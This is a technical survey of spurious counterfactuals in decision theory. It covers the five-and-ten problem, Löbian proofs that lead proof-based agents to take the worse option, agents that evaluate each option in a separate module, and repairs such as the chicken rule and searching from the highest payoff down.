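# Spurious counterfactuals in agents that evaluate their options with separate modules

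## What it means to evaluate options separately, and when a counterfactual is spurious

An agent that compares several options takes only one, but it estimates what would happen if it took each of them. Each estimate is an action counterfactual, a statement of the form "if the agent took this option, this would happen." A spurious counterfactual is a wrong statement of this form that goes uncorrected because of the agent's own choice. Either the statement becomes vacuously true because the agent never takes the option, or the choice removes the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. The problem comes from decision theory, particularly work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about.

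Separate evaluation is easiest to see in an agent with two kinds of part, modules and a selector. Each option *a* has its own module, a process inside or attached to the agent, which returns a number *v(a)* estimating the option's worth. The selector chooses the option with the largest value. It works the same way whether a module is a proof search, a trained network or a simulation. Much of the design's appeal comes from keeping the modules separate, since they can run in parallel, an engineer can replace one without changing the rest, and a mistake in one should not affect the others.

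In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe the same recipe as a single loop that goes through the available actions, calculates the expected utility if the agent took each one, and picks the action with the highest. They point out that this looks trivial but isn't. The difficulty is in specifying what "if the agent took" means.

### The function that the selector needs

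The selector computes arg max *f(a)*, the action at which a function *f* from actions to payoffs is largest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about embedded agents, uses two characters to explain when such a function exists. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. He sits outside the game and can ask what any sequence of presses would produce, so for him *f* is the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

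This is clearest for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program has exactly one output, so the world determines the value of *f* only at that point. Garrabrant posed this as a puzzle in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by abramdemski and Garrabrant that covers the same ground as the survey. Suppose an agent chooses a probability *p* of taking the better of two options, and it proves both that *p* = 1/2 and that its utility is 7.5. The puzzle is whether it has proved that utility is 7.5 for every *p*. The function 5 + 5*p* also equals 7.5 at *p* = 1/2, as do infinitely many others. To choose among these functions, the agent must replace its own action in the world with something else and work out what follows.

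The designer of a decision problem separates the agent from the world without noticing. The designer describes the world with the agent left out, and can then insert different agents and compare their scores. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this separation is already most of the work of evaluating options, and that an agent inside the world cannot do it the same way because it never observes its functional relationship to its surroundings.

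### A $5 bill and a $10 bill

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10.

Suppose an agent has one module that evaluates taking $5 and another that evaluates taking $10. The agent gets whatever amount it takes, so the modules should return 5 and 10. If the $10 module returns 0 instead, the selector compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. No outcome then contradicts the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the agent never takes the $10.

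A module that thought only about the world outside the agent would have to be oddly incompetent to misjudge a world this simple. But a module may also know things about the agent. If it knows that the agent will take the $5, then the question of what would happen if the agent took the $10 is about an event the module knows will not occur, and many ordinary methods of reasoning give unreliable answers to such questions. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that reason about their own proofs, to show that a reasonable-looking agent can take the $5 for this reason, and that thinking longer does not correct the mistake.

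People take the $10. One reader of the survey asked which part of the human procedure was supposed to be hard to formalize. Demski's answer, reproduced in the comments on *Decision Theory*, was that people may well hold absurd counterfactuals too. Someone sure of taking the $10 might believe they would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, but a formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about the better one.

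### Three readings of "if the agent takes the $10"

English distinguishes two kinds of conditional that a designer can easily confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because someone killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. A selector needs conditionals of the second kind, which have three competing formal readings.

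The **material conditional** is the "if" of introductory logic. It is false when its first half is true and its second half is false, and true otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Indicative Conditionals*). For example, once the agent takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example of an evaluator that relies on this reading. A program always outputs "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. An evaluator that searches for proofs can prove that the program never outputs Med. Assuming that it does output Med is then a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the evaluator can also prove that outputting Med leads to the top payoff of 3. It may then name Med as the best choice.

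The module can compute a **conditional probability**, which is the probability of an outcome given the information that the agent took the $10. For example, it can compute the share of cases in which the agent ends up $10 richer, out of all the cases in which it takes the $10. The formula is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which has no value when P(A) is zero, so an agent certain of taking the $5 gets 0/0 from its $10 module.

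A little uncertainty about which action the agent will take turns 0/0 into a defined number, but that number may not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes an inferior action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. If it takes the best action, its hardware has been damaged, and it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. A $10 module that reasons this way estimates the value of having the $10 and a damaged agent. Damage and taking the $10 really are correlated, because damage could cause the agent to take the $10, but the selector needed to know the effects of taking it.

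In an **intervention**, someone sets the action from outside. For example, they might fix the agent's action at "take the $10", whatever it was about to do, then let the world run on and count the money, which comes to $10. Intervening in a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, takes three steps: deleting every arrow leading into the action, setting the action to the chosen value, and recomputing everything downstream. The deletion matters most, because it stops the module from reasoning backward from the action to the kind of agent that would have taken it.

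Philosophers have long distinguished between the last two readings. In a 1978 paper summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper defined two kinds of expected utility. One uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of an act would be. The other uses the probabilities of statements like "if I were to do this, that would happen" and measures how well the act brings about what the agent wants.

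Intervention gives the right answer about the two bills, but it needs a model in which the agent's action is a single point that someone can set, whereas a real machine's action arises from a great many transistors. Soares and Fallenstein ask how such a model, which leaves out the parts that get hot, would handle an agent that might overheat and whose actions differ in how much computation they take.

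Intervention also gives contested answers in Newcomb-like problems, where a payoff depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Intervening on one program leaves the other's chance of cooperating fixed at some *p*, so cooperation scores 2*p* and defection scores 2*p* + 1, which is higher for every *p*. Conditioning reflects that the two programs must act alike, so it scores cooperation at 2 and defection at 1 and recommends cooperating. Decision theorists still disagree about which is right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a mathematical framework for agents that learn alongside one another. In this framework, an agent considering an action to which its own policy gives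 zero probability infers that a universe other than the true one governs the world. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma is then an equilibrium, so this kind of inference can be useful even though it looks like a defect in the five-and-ten problem.

The standard philosophical theories of the English "would" don't give the designer a usable conditional, because they make any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause trivially true, including "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger". If a program's source code settles that it takes the $5, then "this program takes the $10" is a logical impossibility, and any "would" sentence that supposes it is trivially true, just as the material conditional is. Some philosophers reject this treatment and add impossible worlds to the theory, but they have not agreed on what makes one impossible world closer to reality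 than another. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent of this kind needs to reason about logically impossible suppositions, which rules out most existing accounts.

In the proof-based version of the five-and-ten problem, spurious counterfactuals seem to arise only because people tried to use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if". A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* gives this explanation for the problem in general, but it is too narrow. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that compares conditional expectations and has no material conditional in its decision rule. The agent can still settle on the $5 because nothing ever tests its estimate for the $10.

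### Spurious error and ordinary error

Every estimator makes mistakes, and most of them are not spurious. In the spurious cases that Demski and Garrabrant describe, a counterfactual marks an action as poor, so the agent avoids it. Avoiding the action then either removes the feedback that would have corrected the counterfactual or helps to make it "true". A wrong estimate is therefore spurious if the agent's choice itself makes it "true" or blocks its correction, and is otherwise an ordinary error.

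The $10 module passes the test when it returns 0 because it has derived that the agent takes the $5. Read as a material conditional, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is false if the agent takes the $10 and true if the agent takes the $5, and it causes the agent to take the $5. An estimate is self-fulfilling if it causes the choice under which it looks correct.

Suppose the $10 module has a bad camera and reads the bill as a $1 bill. The agent takes the $5 bill and ends up with $5 less than it could have had. If both bills stay on the table and the module gets a clearer picture before the next round, whichever bill the agent took, this case fails the test. The error is noise, and better cameras or more pictures will reduce it.

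The same error would be spurious if the module learned a bill's value only when the agent took that bill. As long as the selector acted on the smudged reading, the agent would leave the $10 untaken, nobody would observe the result of taking it, and the error would persist. The error's size and origin would be the same as before. Whether an error is spurious depends on how the estimate, the choice and the later evidence connect, so inspecting a module on its own may not reveal it.

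Whether the agent discovers an error also depends on the error's direction. An overestimate that leads the agent to choose an option is corrected by the payout. If the $10 module had returned a million, the agent would have taken the $10 and seen that the estimate was wrong. If the $5 module had returned 12, the agent would have taken the $5 and found the mistake in the same way. An underestimate of a good option can last because the agent may never choose that option, which is why the literature mostly describes spurious counterfactuals as unfairly *low* valuations.

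The two halves of the test call for different remedies. If the choice only hides the evidence, taking the $10 once would settle the matter, and the remaining question is how much the agent would lose by trying it. The module's logic contains no error to find when the choice makes the statement true. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012), an early post on the subject, calls proofs of this type "spurious". UDT is updateless decision theory, one of the theories that researchers tried to build on such proofs. Demski and Garrabrant use "spurious proof" only for the logical case and "spurious counterfactual" for the wider family.

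Calling a counterfactual wrong presupposes that there is a right one, and people do not always agree on what it is, as the twin prisoner's dilemma shows. Demski and Garrabrant raise the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals at all, only ones that agents invent. They think the puzzle would remain even then, since intelligent agents evidently do something when they decide, and it usually works. The two bills are a useful example because nobody defends 0 as the value of taking a $10 bill, so the dispute hardly affects them.

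### How the choice gets into a module

Separating the modules does not by itself keep the agent's choice out of their reasoning. The $10 module may never see what the $5 module returns, but its question is still about the agent, which includes the selector. The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent should not infer the utility in a counterfactual from the fact that it made the decision. This is a sound rule for modules, but they can break it in at least three ways.

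A module that can read the selector's code or predict its output can work out which option the selector will choose, and use that as a premise when evaluating its own option.

Training can have the same effect without any reasoning about the selector. If a module gets data only from rounds in which its option was chosen, earlier choices have filtered that data. If its option is never chosen, it gets no data.

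A module may also assume something about the other modules. To evaluate taking the $10, it has to include an explanation of how the agent came to take it. If it predicts that the $5 module will win, it may infer that the $5 module must have failed, and give the $10 a lower value because of that failure, even though taking the $10 would not cause it.

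## How a module can prove that a good option is bad

The error is easiest to follow in a module that works by formal proof, because a reader can check every step. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, set out the basic design in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A deterministic world function calls a deterministic agent function and returns a utility. Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a technical note from December 2013, that for each action, Slepnev's agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, its utility is *n*". The agent then takes the action with the largest *n*.

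### The agent and its universe

Demski and Garrabrant use a compact version of this agent for the two bills. In outline, the two programs are:

```
A():   for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences like
           "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
           where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
       if any proof found has x > y, return 5
       otherwise, return 10

U():   if A() = 5, return 5
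       if A() = 10, return 10
```

The agent A and the universe U are both programs, and U pays out whatever A takes. Each can refer to the other's source code through quining, a technique that lets a program contain a description of its own text.

The design looks safe because the $10 is the default, and the agent gives it up only if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more. In the comments on his and Garrabrant's post, Demski recalls that someone once seriously proposed an agent like this. He thinks the example matters because a programmer who has never heard of spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident.

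### Why the agent takes the $5

Write □X for "X is provable". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about sentences of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". If a formal system proves a sentence of that form, then it also proves P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds like ordinary trust in proofs, so one would expect a system to be able to prove it for any P. By the theorem, the system can do this only when it can also prove P itself. For example, a consistent system cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would then prove 0 = 1. The theorem comes up often in this field because it illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, according to *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began.

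Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent's search to reach.
2. The agent finds that proof. It has *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, so *x* > *y*, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent did not take the $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
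5. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 4 relied only on the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out too, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every line of this is valid, and P is true of an agent that takes the $5. More thinking therefore doesn't help, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The usual form of the theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, while the agent's search has to stop somewhere. But logicians have versions for bounded searches that work in much the same way.

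*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the error more simply. The agent's rule amounts to "if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, take the $5." Stated this way, the rule is clearly bad, because a proof that the agent will do something is no reason to do it. The flaw is harder to see in P because the payoffs make the rule look like a comparison.

The same kind of loop can also be useful. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. By a bounded version of Löb's theorem, both find the proof and cooperate, even though it seems that both searches should fail because neither program could go first.

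The argument doesn't work equally well for the $10. With the bills swapped, P′ is the statement "if the agent takes the $10 it gets 10, and if it takes the $5 it gets 0." To use Löb's theorem, the system would have to prove that if P′ is provable, the agent takes the $10. But the agent needs a proof only to take the $5, as one commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post noted. It takes the $10 only if it finds no proof that favors the $5. The obvious way to rule out such a proof is to assume that the system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

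Fallenstein attributes the problem to comparing options. An agent that takes an action only after proving that it achieves some fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7, never has to evaluate an action that it won't take. It could take the $5 only after proving that the $5 yields at least 7, which a sound system cannot prove because the $5 yields 5. An agent that ranks its options also has to prove something about the options it rejects, and any conditional about what happens if it takes one of them is vacuously true. Fallenstein shows that an agent that keeps a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better has the same weakness. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is of this kind, with the $10 as its fallback.

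### Dividing the search between modules

Suppose a designer splits the search between two modules. The $5 module searches only for proofs of "if the agent takes the $5, it gets *x*", and the $10 module searches only for proofs of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets *y*". The selector then compares *x* and *y*. Slepnev's agent already searched each option separately, but within a single program. Using modules that have no access to each other directly extends Demski and Garrabrant's argument, though they do not state the result.

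The split helps less than one might hope, because the two modules together can prove exactly what the undivided agent could, apart from small differences in proof length. A proof of "X and Y" gives a proof of X and a proof of Y, and separate proofs of X and Y can be combined into a proof of "X and Y".

A selector might collect every proof the modules find and take the $5 if any pair of values favors it. The $5 module reads the universe program and correctly proves that the $5 yields 5. Let Q be "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". If the $10 module can prove Q, the selector has the pair 5 and 0, so it takes the $5. The agent then hasn't taken the $10, so Q is vacuously true. A $10 module that has the code of the selector and of the $5 module can follow this argument, so it proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem it proves Q, and the agent takes the $5.

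The modules never exchanged messages, because the $10 module could work out the $5 module's answer from the $5 module's code. The argument works if both modules have the selector's code, although only the $10 module uses that code. The $5 module's estimate was accurate throughout, and an engineer who tested that module would find nothing wrong.

Checking the modules' proofs doesn't help either. cousin_it built an example in which a separate search program gives the agent a proof. The agent checks the proof, and if it validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields at most 5. If this statement is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the statement comes true. So by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and the agent gets 5 when another action would have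 yielded 10, even though the proof was valid and the agent checked it correctly. cousin_it concludes that a guarantee that a module returns valid arguments isn't enough to make the module safe for this type of agent to use.

The argument fails if the $10 module cannot prove facts about the selector. Such a module can suppose that it has proved Q, but it cannot conclude from this that the selector takes the $5, so it cannot prove □Q → Q. It has only the universe program, with the agent as an unknown input, and from that it proves that taking the $10 yields 10. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the same point about a single agent. The spurious proof disappears if the prover does not have the agent's source code as an axiom, but this works by restoring a clean boundary between the decision process and everything else.

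In Slepnev's setup, the world's program calls the agent, so a complete copy of that program includes the agent's code. To keep that code from the module, the designer would have to supply the world's program with the agent blanked out everywhere it appears, including in any copies or predictions of the agent.

### When each module reports only its first proof

A module that stops at its first proof and reports the value it proved is a more natural design. Whether the agent then takes the $5 depends on the order in which the modules search.

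Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out this case for a single program that evaluates its actions one at a time. For each action, the program goes through a list of possible payoffs in order and stores the first one for which "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" is provable. An idealized device called a halting oracle determines whether each statement is provable, so no search runs out of time. The program then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The mathematics is the same if a separate module evaluates each action.

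A module of this kind can return only the true payoff or the first value on its list. Suppose the system can prove a wrong value for some option. It can also prove the true value, and an option cannot have two payoffs, so it can prove that the agent does not take that option. It can then prove every conditional about the option, including the one for the first value on the list, so the module returns that value.

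Benson-Tilsen derives from this a theorem that gives the agent's action from the true payoffs and the first value on each list. In the two-bill case, with ties going to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first value on the $10 module's list is less than both 5 and the first value on the $5 module's list. Four cases illustrate this condition.

| $5 module starts at | $10 module starts at | Reported values ($5, $10) | Bill taken |
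|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5, 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5, 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | $10 |

The last two rows also contain spurious estimates. For a bill worth 5, the $5 module returns 0 in the third row and 10 in the fourth. Neither estimate does harm, because the agent still takes the better bill.

The third row is also fragile, even though both modules go through 0, 5 and 10 in the same order. If ties go to the $5 instead, the agent takes the $5. The system can prove that if the agent provably refuses the $10, the $10 module reports 0 and the $5 module reports either 0 or 5. Under the new rule the agent takes the $5 in both cases, so the system proves that if the agent provably refuses the $10, it does refuse it. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that the agent refuses the $10. A designer would have little reason to worry about the tie rule, since the true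 payoffs, 5 and 10, do not tie. Benson-Tilsen also proves that only a starting value at least as high as any possible payoff guarantees the best action in every such problem. Such a starting value has the same effect as the chicken rule, a repair in which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take.

Search order also answers a common objection to the original derivation. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges the step from "P is provable" to "the agent acts on P", because an agent that halts at the first proof comparing the bills might find one favoring the $10 before it reaches P. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier, and it generally cannot. The post concludes that the argument works only for an odd agent that looks only for one particular sentence.

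The objection holds for agents that act on the first proof they find. Benson-Tilsen notes that the same steps need knowledge of the search order, and that if they were always available, the agent could prove by the same route that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. The objection does not apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. A proof that favors the $10 does not end that agent's search or change its output, so it doesn't matter which proof comes first. The agent also doesn't need to prove one particular sentence, since any proof with *x* > *y* will do.

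### Short proofs first

The fallback in Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a slight cheat, as they admit, because it treats the two bills differently from the start. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what the actions lead to and then takes the better action. The universe program is two lines long, and those lines are enough to prove that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 10. If the agent tries short proofs first, it finds this proof early and takes the $10.

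This works only because the universe is so simple. cousin_it describes adding a long, complicated computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10. An ordinary proof that this branch pays 10 then has to cover the whole computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it needs only the agent's code and the easy branch. Once the computation is complex enough, the spurious proof is shorter, and a search that starts with short proofs finds it first. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about replacing the universe with one that provably behaves identically but is harder to predict.

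The harder it is to work out what would happen if the agent took the $10, the more likely a $10 module is to rely on a proof that the selector won't take it, which may be much shorter. This can happen without anyone intending it. Demski points out that people who build theorem provers usually treat the proofs as a fixed collection to search through, and don't ask whether the order of the search could affect which theorems are true.

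Choosing the right action doesn't show that the agent reasoned soundly, either. If the long computation ends by yielding 0 instead of 10, action 1 really is best, but cousin_it notes that the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof.

One commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post suggested that the selector wait for more proofs and use the highest value proved for each option. The commenter argued that the agent would then take the $10 even if the spurious proofs were shorter, provided it searched long enough. The search time needed depends on the universe.

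Researchers at a MIRI workshop hoped for a time that proof length could separate good counterfactuals from bad ones. They conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", then B is what would really happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer. An agent can take action 1, which yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not, or action 2, which always yields 5. It takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10.

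Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. But there is a short proof that it pays 0:

- If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded.
- The axioms then prove both that the agent takes action 1 and that it gets 10, so they prove their own consistency.
- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so action 1 pays 0.

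In a version where the agent searches proofs up to length *n*, the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Any proof of the correct conditional must be longer than *n*, because the agent would take action 1 if it found one. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong counterfactual. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a revised criterion, but that criterion also has a counterexample.

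### Being 95% sure

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% certain it is in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. They are replying to the common suggestion that the problem would disappear because real agents are never completely certain about the world.

Suppose the $10 module assigns 95% probability to the five-and-ten world above and 5% to another world, where the $5 option pays 5 and the $10 option pays *v*. If the module can prove "in the five-and-ten world, taking the $10 yields 0", its estimate for the $10 is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × *v*. The $5 module's estimate is 5. If *v* = 10, the $10 module's estimate is only 0.5, so the selector takes the $5, which makes the sentence true. The Löbian argument therefore still works when the sentence is restricted to the five-and-ten world. The selector would take the $10 only if *v* were more than 100.

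Uncertainty about the agent's own action doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate either, as the cosmic-ray example showed.

A commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post proposed a cleverer version, in which the agent chooses a probability for each bill instead of choosing a bill, and no probability can be exactly zero. If the agent proves that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0, it still takes the $10 with a tiny probability ε. The spurious proof predicts an average payoff of 5 − 5ε, but the agent actually gets 5 + 5ε, so acting on the proof can't make its prediction true.

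Garrabrant answered that this is a small amount of exploration rather than uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the $10. If it never took the $10, its uncertainty about its action would be unjustified. He also showed that the loop can return when the agent has an identical twin. Suppose the twin faces the same two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the probability of taking the $10. Since the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5*p*. If it can also prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, it can prove that its payoff is 5 − 5*p*. The proposal has no rule for choosing between two proved functions. If the agent falls back on the $5 when they conflict, both twins take the $5, which completes the loop. The safeguard doesn't prevent this because it covers proofs about the agent's own action, not the twin's.

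### Whether the fault lies only in the "if"

All of these derivations use the material conditional. The commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* who blamed the logical "if" also argued that almost any other formal system would avoid the problem by default. On this view, avoiding the problem is weak evidence that a system handles counterfactuals well, and philosophical argument should count for more.

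The post's author replied that the two best-known alternatives also have problems. Evidential decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities, can end up dividing 0 by 0 when it evaluates taking the $10. Causal decision theory, which uses interventions, does take the $10, but only by imagining a physically impossible event. Suppose a demon destroys the universe whenever something violates the laws of physics. The demon never acts, so it shouldn't affect any decision, but an agent that evaluates an option by imagining a violation will conclude that the option destroys the universe. The commenter conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still held that it is hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

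The objection is right that step 4 fails for any conditional that a false "if" clause does not automatically make true. But the selector still needs a number for the $10, and the way the module should compute it still has to be specified. Benson-Tilsen mentions the easy option of proving what would happen to an arbitrary program that takes the $10, instead of to this agent. That gives correct values for the two bills but defeats the purpose of the design, since Slepnev's agent was supposed to recognize copies of itself in the world and take into account that they will act as it does.

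In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried both graphical models and proof search, and presented both as attempts. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual estimates should match conditional probabilities in real situations, but that the agent should not compute them from those probabilities, so the two can differ in some hypothetical situations. The post's author had not yet constructed such a system.

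Another reader told Demski that people manage by being selectively blind. They imagine taking the $5 and don't notice that they never would. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said that the open problem is to formalize a kind of blindness that reliably gives good results.

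## Stopping a module from reasoning from the agent's own choice

The $10 module goes wrong because it can use the agent's refusal of the $10 as a premise. Designers have tried to remove that premise by making the refusal unprovable, changing the order of the search, or giving the module a different agent to reason about. All of these repairs work for the choice between the two bills, so harder problems are needed to distinguish the repairs.

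### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed that an agent should immediately take any action that it can prove it won't take. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds an agent around this rule, which makes the agent "play chicken with the universe":

1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
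3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is never triggered for the first action on the agent's list if the system is consistent, although the step looks self-destructive. Suppose that action is taking the $10, and that the system proves "the agent does not take the $10". The agent has a halting oracle, so it learns that the proof exists and takes the $10. The system can confirm that its own proof exists, and it has the agent's code, so it also proves that the agent does take the $10. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it never proves that the agent does not take the $10. For actions further down the list, the argument needs the stronger assumption that the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

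Spurious estimates then also disappear. The universe program alone is enough to prove that taking the $10 yields 10. If the $10 module could also prove that taking the $10 yields 0, the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The system cannot prove that, so the module can only return 10.

The module can still read the selector's code, which matters in Newcomb-like problems. In Slepnev's example, the universe program puts $1,000 in one box and, if the agent's code returns 1, $1,000,000 in a second box. It then pays the agent the second box for returning 1, or both boxes for returning 2. The system can prove from the universe program that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000, so the agent returns 1. Intervening only on the final choice would have left the contents of the boxes fixed and favored taking both.

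In a modular agent, the rule belongs in the selector, which has to check for proofs of refusal before it compares any estimates.

For the simple agents in Benson-Tilsen's theorem, whose payoffs depend only on what they do, only the chicken rule or the equivalent search from the highest possible payoff guarantees the best action. The proof constructs a bad case for any other order. If the module with the lowest starting value starts below several possible payoffs, there is a problem where a rival option has one of those payoffs and this module's option has a higher one, but the agent still takes the rival.

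The theorem doesn't cover agents with other designs, and Benson-Tilsen did not find the rule satisfying even where the theorem applies. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could rewrite its code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

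### Playing chicken with a finite search

Real agents don't have halting oracles. *Threatening to do the impossible* describes a version of the rule that uses an ordinary search instead, though the idea is older than the post. For each option, the agent goes through all possible proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it won't take the option, it takes the option at once. If it finds a proof of the option's payoff, it records the payoff and moves on to the next option.

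Let *m* be the length of the first payoff proof that the agent finds for an option. If there were a proof of length at most *m* that the agent refuses the option, the agent would have found it and taken the option. The system could then prove that the agent takes the option by tracing the program's steps, which would make the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, the payoff proof cannot use a proof that the agent refuses the option, because any proof it contains has length at most *m*.

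The post concedes that a wrong payoff could still get through if it had a short proof of some other kind, and suggests continuing the search for refusals a little longer, perhaps to *m* + 100. If the correct payoff has a proof of length *n*, combining it with the proof of the wrong payoff gives a proof of refusal of length roughly *m* + *n*. The longer search therefore rules out the wrong payoff only if it extends the limit by about *n*. The designer doesn't know *n* in advance, and it grows with the complexity of the world.

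The same limit affects an objection about evidence that is only correlated with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other, and brain scans prove that it will picture a 5. A module that supposes the agent takes the $10 then reaches a contradiction without first proving what the agent does. But the contradiction is a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, so an agent with an oracle would find that proof and take the $10. An agent with a finite search finds it only if it searches far enough.

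### Searching from the best payoff down

A later version of the agent has no separate chicken rule. It is described in provability logic, which treats "is provable" as a logical operator with its own rules. The agent lists the possible payoffs from best to worst. Starting with the best, it checks each action in turn for a proof in the system that the action leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action that has one. If no action does, it moves on to the next payoff. If it reaches the end of the list without finding a proof, it takes a default action.

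Soares and Fallenstein explain why this order is enough. Suppose the system proves that the agent does not take the $10. It then also proves, vacuously, that taking the $10 leads to the best payoff on the list. The agent must either take the $10, which contradicts the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best payoff. In a sound system only the second is possible, and the agent actually gets the best payoff.

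Spurious proofs can still exist, but they do no harm. Suppose the agent choosing between the two bills asks about the $10 first. It proves that taking the $10 pays 10, and takes that bill. The system can prove that the agent will do this, so it also proves that the agent refuses the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 would pay 10.

Separate modules can use this design if each starts from the highest possible payoff and works down, which requires the designer to know that payoff. Benson-Tilsen's theorem uses the same search order, so the agent is still playing chicken implicitly.

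Provability logic makes the agent's behavior easy to calculate. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses a universe that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Let A be "the agent takes action 1" and T be "the payoff is 10". The agent first checks whether action 1 provably leads to 10, so

A ↔ □(A → T)

In this universe T is true exactly when A is, so the statement inside the box is equivalent to A → A. This is a tautology and so provable, which means the agent takes action 1. An ordinary computer can calculate the outcome of any problem of this form, with finitely many actions and payoffs, even though the agent itself would need an oracle.

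Fallenstein proved that for each problem in which the payoff provably depends only on the action, such an agent gets the best payoff if the designer adds suitable true axioms to its proof system. This is weaker than it sounds, because the axioms used in the proof simply state the payoff of each action. A later refinement needs only a sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of arithmetic. No single version of the agent can be best on every such problem, since for any agent one can construct a problem that rewards only programs that act differently from it.

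The protection also requires the agent to act on the results of its own search. Soares and Fallenstein's evaluator uses the same search, but it can recommend Med to a program that always outputs Low, because that program ignores the recommendation. The same problem would arise for a module if another component could override the selector. If the override provably rules out an option, the module can prove the highest payoff for that option, and nothing the selector does will make that proof inconsistent.

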